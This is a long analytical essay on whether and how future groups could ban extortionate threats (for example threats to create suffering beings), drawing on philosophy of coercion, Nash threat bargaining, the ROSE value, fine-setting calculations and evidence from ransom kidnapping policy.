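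To apply a ban on threats, a court must determine whether Alice would have done the harm if nobody could pay her to stop. She has an obvious reason to say she would. Suppose her people would hold 10 hunts a year, but she tells Bob that they plan 50 and asks him to pay for each one they cancel. If she wouldn't actually hold the other 40, she is cheating him. If she has committed to holding all 50 unless he pays, the same proposal contains a trade over 10 hunts and a threat to hold 40 more. The court would have to estimate how many hunts her people would have held if Bob had no money or didn't care.

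For evidence, it could check whether her people also hunt where nobody objects, or where the only objectors are known never to pay. A practice that appears only next to rich and sensitive neighbours looks suspicious. But a group that expected such checks could keep up the practice everywhere, which would make its threat look like a sincere practice and create more of the harm the ban was supposed to prevent.

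Alice could also avoid stating any demand. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, distinguishes conditional threats, which state what the listener must do, from categorical threats, which look like the announcement of a plan, and covert threats, which only hint at what the speaker will do. In one example, a group of friends chooses a film that one of them doesn't want to see, and he says, "I'm going home." He may be threatening to leave unless they change their minds, or he may have remembered that he left the oven on. Schiller says that a threat, unlike an announcement, has a recoverable target, meaning something the listeners could do to stop the speaker from carrying it out. Leaving the target unsaid lets the speaker deny having made a threat.

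A party could get around a ban on threats by announcing a plan to create suffering beings, asking for nothing, and waiting for others to offer payment. Lawmakers could respond by forbidding anyone to take payment for giving up a harmful plan. That rule would remove the need to prove a motive, but it would also abolish much of moral trade. Victoria could not pay people to become vegetarians, which Ord counts as a legitimate exchange, and Bob could not pay to end the hunt.

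### Values adopted for the purpose

If others could see exactly what Alice wants, they could tell whether she would create suffering for its own sake, and exaggeration would no longer work. The new-values case shows why this may not be enough.

In the 10/1/100 game, Alice loses 1 if she carries out the threat. If she changes her values so that the harm is worth 2 to her, a refusal leads to (+2, −100) instead of (−1, −100). If Bob then pays 10 to prevent the harm, she is better off by 8 than if she had caused it, and he is better off by 90. An inspector who looks only at Alice and Bob's present preferences sees a very good trade. But before she changed her values, the default was (0, 0), and compared with that, Bob has lost 10.

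A philosophical debate about offers suggests a remedy. David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers work at very low pay to a destitute person on an island. This looks like an offer, since the islander is better off taking it. But if the employer has prevented the islander from leaving, say by stopping anyone from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because he compares it with what would have happened without the employer's interference. A court could similarly set the baseline at the time before Alice changed her values and ask whether she would have changed them if nobody could respond.

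This question may have no clear answer when values change gradually. Forethought expects that some people will modify themselves into many different forms and rely on AI advisers with different personalities, so their values could change a lot for ordinary reasons. A group might also come to value a practice without anyone planning it. If neighbours pay groups that do upsetting things, those groups will have more resources and may grow. Their children may then sincerely value what they grew up with. Nobody in such a group adopted its values in order to extort, but the payments still explain why the practice is so common.

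A cut-off date would be easier to apply. The law could treat a harmful practice as sincere if the group already had it when the ban began, and as strategic if the group adopted it later. But this would favour old values over new ones, so a group that changed its mind after honest reflection would have fewer rights than one that had never reflected.

Targets can change their values too. Under a rule based only on what the target minds, Bob could come to hate something that Alice does and then claim that her offer to stop is extortion. A court might therefore ignore any preference that somebody adopted for strategic reasons. But it would then have to ignore surrogate goals, which their owners adopt to influence how others threaten them. The law could not punish threats against surrogates more lightly if it did not recognise harm to surrogates, because it would not punish those threats at all.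 It could make an exception for surrogates, but it would need a way to tell protective changes of values from exploitative ones.

### The blackmail paradox

A list of forbidden acts would avoid these questions about motives. A proposal would be illegal if it threatened an act on the list, and legal otherwise. Under Berman's principle, threatening an act is wrong exactly when carrying it out would be wrong, which seems to support using such a list.

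Blackmail is a well-known problem for that principle. It is usually legal to tell a woman that her husband is having an affair, and it is legal to want a rival for a job to drop out. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein (1999) describes Abigail, who wants the same job as Burt and threatens to tell his wife about his affair if he applies. Finkelstein considers this threat clearly unjustifiable. The paradox is that Abigail may do each thing separately but does wrong when she makes one depend on the other.

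Philosophers disagree about what makes such a threat wrong. Grant Lamond suggests that a threatener proposes to do something because the target does not want it. This is close to the motive test, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the motive cannot be enough, since a host who seats a social rival between two bores also does so because the rival will dislike it, yet needs no special justification. Stephen White argues that a threatener makes the target responsible for preventing an outcome that should not be the target's responsibility. This fits the forest case well. The forest is in Alice's territory and its survival was never Bob's responsibility, but her proposal makes him feel he will be to blame if it burns.

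Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, rejects the principle more directly. Picking somebody's pocket is wrong, but a threat to do it is almost powerless, since the victim can now watch her wallet. Anderson also argues that a man who falsely tells you somebody else is going to attack you has wronged you, though perhaps not criminally, whereas he may be guilty of assault if he falsely says he will attack you himself. He intends no violence in either case, so an intention to do wrong cannot explain the difference. Anderson thinks it comes from the power that threateners use over their targets, which may rest on their own strength or on the record of others who carried out similar threats.

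This account explains why threatening a lawful act can be wrong, but it would be hard to turn into a rule because a court would have to judge how vulnerable the target was and where the threatener's power came from. Anderson also accepts that the account applies to every threat backed by such power, including those a government makes to enforce just laws, and that each needs a justification.

The paradox means that a ban that lists forbidden acts will have gaps that threateners can use. Alice may legally burn her own forest, so the list would not cover her threat to do so. Legal definitions that depend on crime have the same weakness. The United States Supreme Court's definition of a "true threat", which Schiller quotes, would not cover Alice's threat either, because it covers only serious statements of an intent to commit unlawful violence, whether or not the speaker means to carry it out.

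The gaps would probably be largest for unusual values. For example, a group might find it terrible for anyone, anywhere, to carve a certain sacred name into stone, which nobody else would think to ban. The group could ask to add this to the list, but it would then have to tell everyone what it hates most. That would be a reasonable bargain if the others agreed to the ban and kept it, but if they refused, the group would have made itself easier to threaten without gaining any protection.

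### Threats made in defence

A list would also cover some threats that most people want to allow. Finkelstein discusses a military commander who threatens an enemy with disproportionate retaliation to prevent an attack. Making the threat may be permissible even though carrying it out would ordinarily be wrong. Critics of nuclear deterrence reject this because they think it is wrong to intend to do something wrong. A ban based on their principle would forbid many deterrent threats.

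Larry Alexander takes the opposite view, arguing that any threat of force is legitimate if it discourages a wrongful act and gives fair warning. This allows too much because, as he admits, a town could set up a machine gun to fire automatically at people who trespass on the courthouse lawn, provided it publicised the gun well enough. Finkelstein thinks there must be limits on which deterrent threats are legitimate but sees no clear way to determine them.

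Baumann defines retaliation as a harmful response to another's harmful or uncooperative act. He thinks people accept it for practical reasons, because the possibility of retaliation supports cooperation and benefits most people, while the possibility of extortion harms most people. This gives lawmakers a reason to exempt defensive threats from a ban, and lawful punishment would need a similar exemption. But exempting defensive threats requires an agreed definition of an attack. If Alice believes Bob's galaxy rightly belongs to her, she can describe his refusal to hand it over as an attack and her extortion as self-defence.

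Even the distinction between harming and failing to help doesn't reliably separate threats from trades. Some countries punish people who don't help in an emergency. Baumann notes that such laws technically extort an egoist, who would otherwise have walked past, but most people see them as legitimate because they benefit the average person.

### Forbidding the worst acts outright

If motives are too hard to prove, lawmakers could instead forbid the worst acts, such as creating beings that suffer, whatever the reason. The ban would then apply whether or not Alice had changed her values or made a demand.

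A ban harms people who sincerely value the forbidden act. An invented example shows how many it might affect. Suppose 1,000 groups offer to stop harmful practices in return for payment. Of these, 900 sincerely value the practice and 100 took it up only to be paid. A court that judges motives correctly nine times in ten will catch 90 of the extortionists, miss 10, and wrongly condemn 90 sincere groups. An outright ban will stop all 1,000 groups. It will prevent 10 more threats than the court, but it will also forbid 810 more sincere practices, or 81 for each extra threat prevented.

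Whether this is worthwhile depends on why someone objects to threats. If Bob mainly fears losing his resources to extortion, he has little reason to stop people from doing what they sincerely value. If he mainly cares about suffering, a sincere practice is as bad for the animals as a strategic one. He would see harm in all 820 practices that the court lets continue, and would prefer the outright ban even if nobody ever made threats. Other groups will notice that he wants more from the ban than protection against extortion.

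The objection would be weak if the ban covered only acts that nobody values. But many groups might want things that involve suffering, even if perhaps very few want suffering for its own sake. Forethought mentions that humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and most people who eat them presumably don't want to hurt them. It also suggests that future people might create digital servants with bad lives because the servants are useful. A ban on creating suffering beings would affect both practices unless it exempted ordinary purposes, and courts would then have to judge motives again.

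Lawmakers could instead forbid only suffering that is extremely intense or enormous in scale. This rule would cover fewer sincere practices and still prevent the worst threats from being carried out, but threats of lesser suffering would remain legal. In the game, if the harm were limited to 20 instead of 100, the target would yield only when it thought the threat was at least 50 percent likely to be real, rather than 10 percent. This would weaken extortion, but the threatener could still obtain the full concession of 10 from a target that was sure the threat was real.

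An outright ban also has to name the acts it forbids, so it has the same gaps as the list. It would protect Bob's forest only if it forbade destroying forests, and it would protect the group with the sacred name only if it forbade everyone to carve that name. The most workable arrangement may be to forbid a few extreme acts outright and apply a motive test to everything else. Courts would then make mistakes mainly in cases where less was at stake, though for a group with unusual values, everything it cares about might be left to the motive test.

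## Would every party accept the ban?

Even a precise definition of a threat would not give threateners a reason to accept a ban. Alice loses something by renouncing threats, including those she would never have had to carry out, and bargaining theory can be used to calculate how much.

### What a threat is worth if nobody carries it out

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations where threats matter. In his model, each party first announces what it will do if negotiations break down. The disagreement point is what each party would get in that case. The parties then cooperate to make their total as large as possible and share the gains over the disagreement point.

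Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a simple formula for the case where the parties can transfer payoffs to each other, as they can with money. Let *s* be the largest total the parties can produce together, and let *a* and *b* be what Alice and Bob would get if talks failed. Then:

- Alice gets *s*/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2
- Bob gets *s*/2 − (*a* − *b*)/2

Only the difference between *a* and *b* matters, so Alice benefits from announcing something that would leave her worse off by 1 if it would leave Bob worse off by more than 1.

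In a made-up example, Alice and Bob can produce 100 by cooperating or 40 each by using their resources separately. The disagreement point, which is what each gets if talks fail, is (40, 40). They split the gain from cooperating equally, so each gets 50. If only Alice can spend 5 to make the other lose 45, and she announces that she will do so if talks fail, the disagreement point becomes (35, −5). Splitting the gain equally now gives Alice 70 and Bob 30. Because they reach an agreement, she never carries out the threat, but a ban on threats would still reduce her share from 70 to 50.

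In general, a threat that costs *c* and inflicts *h* is worth (*h* − *c*)/2 to the threatener. In the 10/1/100 game, the threatener demanded an asset worth 10. If the two sides could also bargain over the size of the concession, and the target could concede any amount, the concession would be 49.5 by this formula.

Kohlberg and Neyman give an example of how much Nash's model differs from theories in which each side acts only in its own interest. One player would normally get 1 and the other 5, but the first can choose an action that leaves both with nothing. She would lose 1 by doing so, so the usual analysis ignores the threat as empty. In Nash's model, the second player pays her 2, and they end up with 3 each. If the action would leave her with −1 instead of 0, she gets only 2.5.

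The result does not depend on the details of Nash's approach. *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, by Kalai and Kalai, finds that all the major solutions for bargaining with threats coincide when there are two parties, complete information and transferable payoffs. However, the parties must carry out their threats if talks fail. If Alice could not commit to harming Bob, she would get 50 with or without a ban. She would also give up little by signing if she expected her targets to refuse her demands. She has the strongest reason to reject a ban when threats work, which is also when Bob most needs one.

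### Threats on both sides

If Alice and Bob can each spend 5 to inflict a loss of 45 on the other, the disagreement point falls to (−10, −10), but the split goes back to 50/50. Neither gains from being able to threaten, yet neither would give up that ability alone, because whoever did would get only 30. Banning threats by both would leave the split unchanged.

Both parties would benefit from the ban if talks sometimes failed. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives a reason to expect such failures, at least at first. Early artificial general intelligences might make incompatible demands of each other, because a system can be intelligent without being good at bargaining. The following table assumes that talks fail 10 percent of the time and that both parties then do what they announced.

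| Who can threaten | Alice's average without a ban | Bob's average without a ban | Each party's average with a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 44 | 44 | 49 |
| Only Alice | 66.5 | 26.5 | 49 |

The ban is worth 5 to each party when both can threaten. If only Alice can threaten, she loses 17.5 from the ban and would favour it only if talks failed more than 80 percent of the time.

The table also assumes that talks fail equally often with and without a ban. Threats might make negotiators more careful, since they would have more to lose. But when both sides can threaten, they would do better without a ban only if talks failed less than a sixth as often as with one.

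A ban could also save the resources that each side would spend on preparing threats. Suppose it takes 10 to acquire the power to inflict harm. Alice gains by acquiring it because it raises her share by 20, and the same is true for Bob. If both acquire it, they still split the 100 equally, but each is left with 40 after spending 10. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a ban that stopped both of them from acquiring the power would leave each 10 better off, even if talks never failed.

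### Agreeing before anyone has the advantage

Parties may agree to a ban more easily before they know who will be able to threaten whom. If Alice and Bob each have an even chance of being the only one able to make threats, and talks fail 10 percent of the time, each expects 46.5 on average without a ban and 49 with one, so both should sign.

If talks never failed, the average would be 50 with or without a ban, which would only remove the gamble between 70 and 30. Parties that dislike risk would still want the ban, and so would parties that care more about their first 30 units than about their last 20. But a party that valued every unit equally would have no reason to sign unless the ban also saved it the resources it would use to prepare threats.

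The parties may reject the ban even when both would gain from it. With a 10 percent failure rate, a party accepts only if it thinks its chance of getting the advantage is below about 56 percent. If Alice and Bob each put their own chance at 60 percent, both refuse, even though their chances cannot add up to more than 100 percent.

Groups today probably know little about which side they will be on, because their values may change so much. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after each walks 10 metres, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. A group that now has no strong feelings about its neighbours' conduct could develop them, and would then become a target.

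However, some groups can already make a good guess about which position they will be in. People who think it is wrong to threaten anyone know that they will never be in Alice's position, and people who care about animals everywhere have reason to think they will be in Bob's. They would certainly gain from a ban. Groups with few scruples and no interest in what happens in others' territory can expect to lose from one, and may prefer to wait.

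Waiting could also make the 20 units more valuable to Alice. Forethought notes that the results of bargaining can depend on when it happens. Many people today want goods they would soon have enough of, so a bargain made now might give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to their resources and be much harder to satisfy. If Alice is nearly as happy with 50 units as with 70, she loses little of value to her under a ban, but if she has come to value every unit equally, she loses the full value of the 20 units.

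An early agreement would still have to last until somebody had the advantage.

### Who would gain and who would lose

How much a group gains from a ban depends largely on how few resources others need to create what it finds terrible. The next table keeps Alice's spending at 5 and varies the harm that each unit does to Bob.

| Harm to Bob per unit Alice spends | Alice's share | Bob's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
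| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 |
| 9 | 70 | 30 |
| 21 | 100 | 0 |

Above 21, the formula gives an amount larger than Bob's entire share. Parties whose values give great weight to suffering, wherever it happens, could easily be in this position, and they would gain most from a ban, even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

The strongest opposition would come from groups that care only about their own territory, want as many resources as possible and are willing to threaten others. A ban would take away their advantage, and they would have little need for its protection. A group satisfied with a modest share would have less reason to object, even if it could threaten its neighbours effectively.

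These calculations put Alice's and Bob's payoffs in the same unit, which is questionable when their values are so different. *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2015) uses a method for payoffs that can't be transferred. It multiplies each party's payoffs by some factor, treats the results as transferable, and finds the solution. That solution counts only if the parties could reach it without actually transferring anything. With two parties there is always exactly one, but with more there may be several, and the parties might disagree about how much each would lose from a ban.

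The same paper extends Nash's model to more parties by calculating the largest difference each possible alliance could force between its own total and everyone else's. In one example, Alice, Bob and Carol can produce 150 together, 80 as any pair, or 40 each alone. Without threats, each gets 50. If Alice can give up 5 to inflict a loss of 45 on Bob, she gets 70, Bob gets 30 and Carol still gets 50. A ban wouldn't change Carol's share, so she has no reason to contribute resources to it.

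If Carol minds the threatened act as much as Bob does, the same spending of 5 would make each of them worse off by 45. The formula then gives Alice 78.3 and the other two 35.8 each. Alice gains more than before, but each target loses less than Bob did when he was the only target, because Carol would no longer gain by siding with Alice against him. A ban would now leave Bob and Carol each better off by 14.2, so they have a reason to campaign for it together.

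### Whether a ban protects the existing division

A ban makes the disagreement point depend on what each party already owns, which suits those who are content with their share. Suppose separate use of resources would give Alice 10 and Bob 70, and they can still produce 100 together. Without threats, they would split it 20/80. If Alice could threaten to spend 5 to inflict a loss of 45 on Bob, her share would rise to 40. A ban would therefore reduce her share by 20, as before, but here she is the poorer party. If she thinks Bob got his resources unfairly, she will see the ban as a way to protect his gains.

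Whether every party would accept the ban also depends on its scope. Economists who study threats in bargaining count a union's announcement of a strike as one. A ban that covered threats to withhold cooperation, as well as threats to create harm, could therefore deprive weaker parties of a tool they have used to improve their position.

But poorer groups will not necessarily be the ones with the power to threaten. If each side can use a tenth of what it would have on its own to harm the other, and each unit spent inflicts a loss of 9, Alice can inflict 9 and Bob 63. The formula then gives Bob 104 and Alice −4, so she would be much better off with the 20 she would get under a ban. A ban therefore helps those content with the existing division only if the discontented are better at threatening, and it protects the poor where wealth buys the power to harm.

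### Paying Alice to sign

Bob could try to get Alice to accept the ban by compensating her. If talks never fail, she loses 20 from the ban and he gains 20, so the only transfer both would accept is 20. Alice then has 70 and Bob has 30, the same as if she had threatened him.

If talks fail 10 percent of the time, the ban creates a small gain for them to share. Alice needs at least 17.5 to accept it, and Bob is willing to give up to 22.5. Even if he gives only 17.5, he ends up with 31.5, compared with 26.5 when she can threaten him. This is a poor deal for Bob if he is mainly worried about extortion, but it could be an excellent one if he is mainly worried about animals suffering, because it removes the one chance in ten that she carries out her threat.

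Paying parties to renounce threats also encourages others to acquire the power to make them. A group that could build the power to harm Bob for 10 and sell its renunciation for 17.5 would gain 7.5. A cut-off date could exclude powers acquired after negotiations began, but Alice may have built nothing and have an advantage simply because she doesn't care about animals.

A demand for compensation is also hard to distinguish from a threat, because Alice is in effect asking for compensation for giving up the option of hurting Bob. If Bob has a policy of refusing threats, he might refuse this too, and then there would be no ban. However, compensating Alice once could prevent all future threats if she keeps her side of the agreement, whereas giving in to one threat may invite another.

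It may be better to offer benefits that do not depend on how much harm a group could do. If the treaty that banned threats also made contracts easier to enforce, and this raised the total from 100 to 140, an equal split would give Alice and Bob 70 each. Alice would lose nothing by signing. Groups that had never been able to threaten anyone would receive the same benefits, so gaining the power to threaten would bring no reward.

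Forethought recommends giving a small share of all resources to groups whose values are easy to satisfy, since giving many of them a nearly ideal future could take very little of the resources in the cosmos. It recommends this because those futures would be valuable, not to prevent threats, but groups that already had nearly everything they wanted would also have less to gain by threatening others. That would leave the groups that always wanted more, which would lose the most from a ban.

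If the ban took effect only once every group had signed, the last to sign could demand almost all of the gain from the ban, so every group would want to be last. The others could go ahead without the last group, but that group would then be free to threaten them.

### Dividing the gains so that threats earn nothing

Another way to deal with Alice's advantage is to change the rule for dividing the gains. An earlier paper by Nash (1950), also called *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived a solution both from a list of properties it should have and from a model of how the parties negotiate. Alice could therefore defend 70/30 as a reasonable award and not just as the most she can get. Bob could reply that a reasonable rule should give no weight to her power to hurt him.

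*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, one of a series of posts on bargaining, starts from what the parties aim for in the standard solution, also known as the cooperative-competitive or CoCo value. Each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's, so hurting the other side is as good as helping itself. The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, is an attempt to remove this incentive. For two parties with transferable payoffs, it gives Alice

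*s*/2 + (*A* − *B*)/2

and Bob the rest. *A* is the most that Alice could extract if she moved first and Bob then responded. For each of her possible actions, one takes the highest total that Bob's response could produce and subtracts the most he could get by responding selfishly, which is what she would have to pay him to cooperate. *A* is the largest of these differences. *B* is the same quantity with Bob moving first.

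In a more detailed version of the first example, if Alice and Bob cooperate, Bob can choose between an equal plan, which gives each of them 50, and a plan that gives Alice 80 and himself 20. Without threats, Alice can extract 100 − 50 = 50 and Bob can also extract 50, so they split the total equally.

Now suppose Alice can spend 5 to inflict a loss of 45 on Bob, whatever he does. If she does, the highest possible total falls from 100 to 50, and the most Bob can get falls from 50 to 5. Alice could then extract only 45, so she does better not to harm him, and the ROSE value stays at 50/50. The harm lowers the total by as much as it lowers the payment Bob requires, so it gains her nothing.

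She does gain if she makes the harm depend on his choice. If she will harm him unless he picks the plan that favours her, he can get at most 20, by picking that plan. The highest total is still 100, so she can extract 80.

| What Alice can do to Bob | Split under Nash's model | Split under the ROSE value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Inflict 45 whatever he does | 70/30 | 50/50 |
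| Inflict 45 unless he picks her plan | 70/30 | 65/35 |
| Inflict 90 unless he picks her plan | 92.5/7.5 | 65/35 |

Under the ROSE value, Alice gains nothing extra by doubling the harm, because 45 was already enough to make Bob choose her plan. Her gain depends on how much she wants from him, not on how badly she could hurt him. This would be a large improvement for groups that give great weight to suffering. But a threat to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources is conditional in the same way, so the ROSE value limits Alice's gain from it but doesn't eliminate it. The ROSE value's inventor acknowledges this weakness, and later reported finding another solution that provably avoids it but still needed a lot of work.

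The rule also leaves some ordinary sellers with very little. One reader gave the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either hand it over or throw it away. He gains nothing from either unless he is paid, so the ROSE value gives him about a cent for the loaf, however much the customer wants it. He can recover the cost of his ingredients only by agreeing on a price before he bakes. The rule in effect treats his refusal to sell as a threat, although most people would call it trade.

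The idea was difficult to extend to more than two parties. An early version could leave a party with less than it could get by walking away. In the inventor's example, the parties are the residents of a shared house and a bomb that will destroy it unless somebody pays it a dollar. The early version paid the bomb too little, so it exploded. The final version averages what each party could extract from those after it, over every possible order of the parties. Each party then gets at least what it could guarantee for itself.

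The mathematical case for the ROSE value is strongest when one party can act and the other can only pay. In that situation, it is the only solution that meets five conditions, including that a tool for hurting the other side should not affect the result. Its inventor has no fully satisfactory proof for the general case. When payoffs are not transferable, a bargain may have several ROSE solutions, and the parties would have to agree on one.

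The rule also gives Alice no reason to accept it. She would get 70 under Nash's model and at most 65 under the ROSE value, so she would lose by adopting the rule, just as she would under a ban. The rule might still give targets a common standard for deciding which demands to resist. Under Yudkowsky's policy of probabilistic yielding, for example, Bob could take 50/50 as the fair split and accept Alice's demand for 70 slightly less than 43 percent of the time. That would not protect him if she had committed to the demand without considering his policy.

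## Enforcing a ban under a common authority

A group that would lose from a ban might still obey it if an authority could punish violations. Suppose all groups live under one authority, which announces a penalty for making threats. By the usual definition, that announcement is itself a threat, so a ban on all threats, taken literally, would forbid the authority from enforcing it.

Reichberg and Syse, in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, count laws as threats in the broadest sense, because states back them with force. They cite Thomas Aquinas's view that the law coerces only people inclined to break it. They think there is a presumption against coercion but that it can be justified, so they don't conclude that law is wrong. Under their broad definition, a ban on threats would have to exempt its own penalties, for reasons that don't also excuse Alice's threats.

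### When punishment is a legitimate threat

One possible reason is that the authority has a right to punish and Alice does not. Reichberg and Syse contrast a school bully, who relies on his size, with a headmaster who threatens to punish him unless he stops. But a group that never accepted the authority may see it as a bigger bully. Reichberg and Syse note that British threats against protesters in India had little moral force because Indians didn't accept that Britain had a rightful place there. So the argument works best for groups that agreed to the ban, which probably need the least deterring.

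The authority also announces its penalties in advance, but so does Alice, and a warning may not justify carrying out a punishment. Punishing her after she has mistreated the animals will not undo the mistreatment. Finkelstein discusses an answer from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who derives the right to punish from a right to threaten punishment in self-defence. Quinn imagines a machine that punishes offenders automatically. If people may switch it on to protect themselves, he argues, they may also carry out the same punishment by hand.

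Finkelstein thinks this skips the hardest step, which is deciding to punish after the offence. Setting up the machine takes a single decision, made while it can still prevent the offence, whereas a judge has to decide again once prevention is impossible. An authority that could bind itself irrevocably would be much like the machine, so her objection might matter less in a future with reliable commitments. She also thinks that discouraging others is not a good enough reason to punish somebody, because it uses that person as an example. The authority could not avoid the problem by bluffing, because a bluff may work once, but people would eventually notice that the penalties never came.

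Reichberg and Syse propose seven conditions for a legitimate threat of armed force:

- The target has done something wrong or shows signs of planning to.
- The matter is serious enough.
- The threatener has the standing to intervene.
- It aims at a stable peace for everyone involved.
- The target can understand the threat.
- The target will not face new demands on the same issue if it complies.
- The penalty would not violate the laws of war or human rights.

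A penalty for extortion could meet all seven conditions. Alice's threat fails the first because Bob has done nothing wrong. She may well make another demand, too.

The conditions also limit how harsh the penalty can be. In 2017 Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" if it made any more nuclear threats. Reichberg and Syse argue that massive strikes could never be a just response to words alone. They conclude that threatening such strikes was therefore wrong, though much less wrong than carrying them out. A ban on threats also punishes words, so by this reasoning its penalties should be moderate even if harsher ones would deter more people.

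Moderate penalties are easier to defend because Alice can avoid them by leaving Bob alone, without losing anything she already has, whereas Bob can avoid her threat only by giving up 10. This difference depends on an agreed definition of a threat.

Punishment also doesn't have to create anything that anyone finds terrible. A fine only moves resources from one group to another, whereas an executed threat in the 10/1/100 game destroys 101 units of value. But the authority can't take more than a violator owns, and a group that has far more than it needs may hardly notice a fine. The authority might then have to take away the means of carrying out threats. Threatening to create suffering in return would be terrible, and it wouldn't deter Alice, because she doesn't mind suffering.

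### Fines for making threats

If targets yield 95 percent of the time, a committed threatener gains 9.45 on average. An authority that detects half of all threats must therefore set a fine above 18.9, or about 19, to make threats unprofitable. The necessary fine rises quickly as detection gets worse:

| Share of threats detected | Fine needed to deter a threat |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 9.45 |
| 50% | 18.9 |
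| 10% | 94.5 |
| 1% | 945 |

Suppose the law treats any fine greater than the threatened harm as disproportionate. The maximum fine is then 100, so the authority has to detect at least 9.45 percent of threats. Below that rate, it must either punish disproportionately or leave threats worth making.

The penalty could include returning what the threatener extorted. If the authority returns the asset whenever it detects a successful threat, the threatener loses an average of 9.5 each time it is caught, and the additional fine only has to exceed 9.4. Returning the asset also gives targets a reason to report threats, as long as the threatener can no longer carry them out.

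A law that punished only executed threats would need much larger fines. The threatener carries out one threat in 20, so even with perfect detection the fine would have to exceed 189. If the authority detected half of the executed threats, the fine would have to exceed 378.

Even so, the law needs a separate penalty for carrying out a threat, since a fine for making threats does not discourage a group from executing one it has already made. Criminologists call the extra discouragement from a heavier penalty for a worse crime marginal deterrence. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) examines Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. Hostage deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping closer to the penalty for murder, and less common after it later raised the penalty for killing a hostage. Other things may have changed at the same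 time, but the pattern fits the theory. It suggests that the authority should fine a group for making a threat and considerably more for carrying it out.

### Penalties for giving in

The authority could instead punish targets that yield. If Bob is certain that Alice will carry out her threat, he loses 10 by yielding and 100 by refusing, so the penalty for yielding must exceed 90 to make him refuse. It can be smaller if he doubts her:

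| Bob's estimate of the chance that Alice carries out the threat | Penalty needed if the authority detects every concession | Penalty needed if it detects half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 80 |
| 100% | 90 | 180 |

A penalty above 90 would hurt Bob about as much as the threatened harm. Penalties for yielding are also least suitable for the worst threats, because the necessary penalty grows with the threatened harm. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the penalty would have to exceed 990, while the fine for making the threat could stay at 19 as long as the demand stayed the same and targets yielded equally often.

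The usual justification for punishing targets is that each concession encourages threats against others. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) cites an estimate that each concession to kidnappers leads to two or three more abductions. If each of these also ended in a concession of 10, other targets would lose 20 to 30, not counting any threats that their own concessions encouraged. A penalty of 30 would make Bob take this loss into account, but he would still yield if he thought the threat was more than 40 percent likely to be real. To stop him from yielding to a threat he was sure was real, the law would have to punish him by more than the harm he had done to others.

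Punishing both sides can make it harder to catch threateners, because a target that has yielded will want to hide both the threat and its own response. If this lowered the share of threats detected from a half to a quarter, the fine needed to deter them would double to 37.8. A law that punished only threateners and returned what they took would give the target a reason to report the threat.

### Baumann's argument from symmetry

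Baumann's *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* gives a reason to take seriously both measures that change how targets react, such as surrogate goals, and measures that make potential threateners less willing or able to threaten. Every executed threat involves both a threatener and a target. Baumann compares this to trying to save lives in a war by influencing ordinary soldiers. Adding up the number of people each soldier can expect to kill gives the expected number of deaths, and so does adding up each soldier's chance of being killed. For a soldier picked at random, preventing the killing he would do is therefore as valuable as preventing his death.

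The argument holds even if a few soldiers do most of the killing, but only for a soldier picked at random. Suppose 1,000 groups carry out 50 threats among them. The average group carries out 0.05 threats and suffers 0.05. If ten groups carry out all 50, stopping one of them prevents five threats from being carried out, a hundred times as many as protecting an average target would. An authority that can identify those ten groups should therefore concentrate on them.

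Baumann recognises that the worst threateners may instead be the ones outsiders can influence least, in which case it is better to improve how targets respond. He regards the symmetry as a starting point that further knowledge can easily overturn, and it compares only the value of success on each side, not the difficulty. He also says that a target can share responsibility without being to blame, so the argument does not support punishing targets.

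### What refusing ransoms has achieved

Kidnapping for ransom offers some evidence, because governments have tried both refusing concessions and punishing kidnappers. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compares three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. It estimates that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 percent more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

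These figures support refusal, but the countries' policies differed less in practice than in public. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the share of cases in which kidnappers obtained concessions:

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
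| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union except Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even when the American and British governments said they would not pay, kidnappers got something in about one case in ten. In the 10/1/100 game, that success rate would be just enough to make threats profitable. Kidnappers face different risks, but the comparison shows that a refusal policy may have to be very consistent to deter threats.

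Jenkins finds little evidence that the American policy has reduced kidnappings. A terrorism database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 British, 143 French and 108 German citizens. The American total was 78 in the 1970s, when the policy began, and 118 in the 1990s. He accepts that there might have been even more kidnappings without the policy, as Brandt and colleagues argue. The raw counts don't show whether the policy worked, because they also depend on how many citizens each country has in dangerous places and how much the kidnappers hate that country.

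Refusing to pay ransoms also seems to be worse for the hostages. Jenkins describes a West Point study which found that jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of those from other Western countries. Another study, by the think tank New America, found that such groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union but only one in four Americans. Neither study found that citizens of countries that pay were kidnapped unusually often. Jenkins thinks hostility towards the United States explains part of the difference in deaths.

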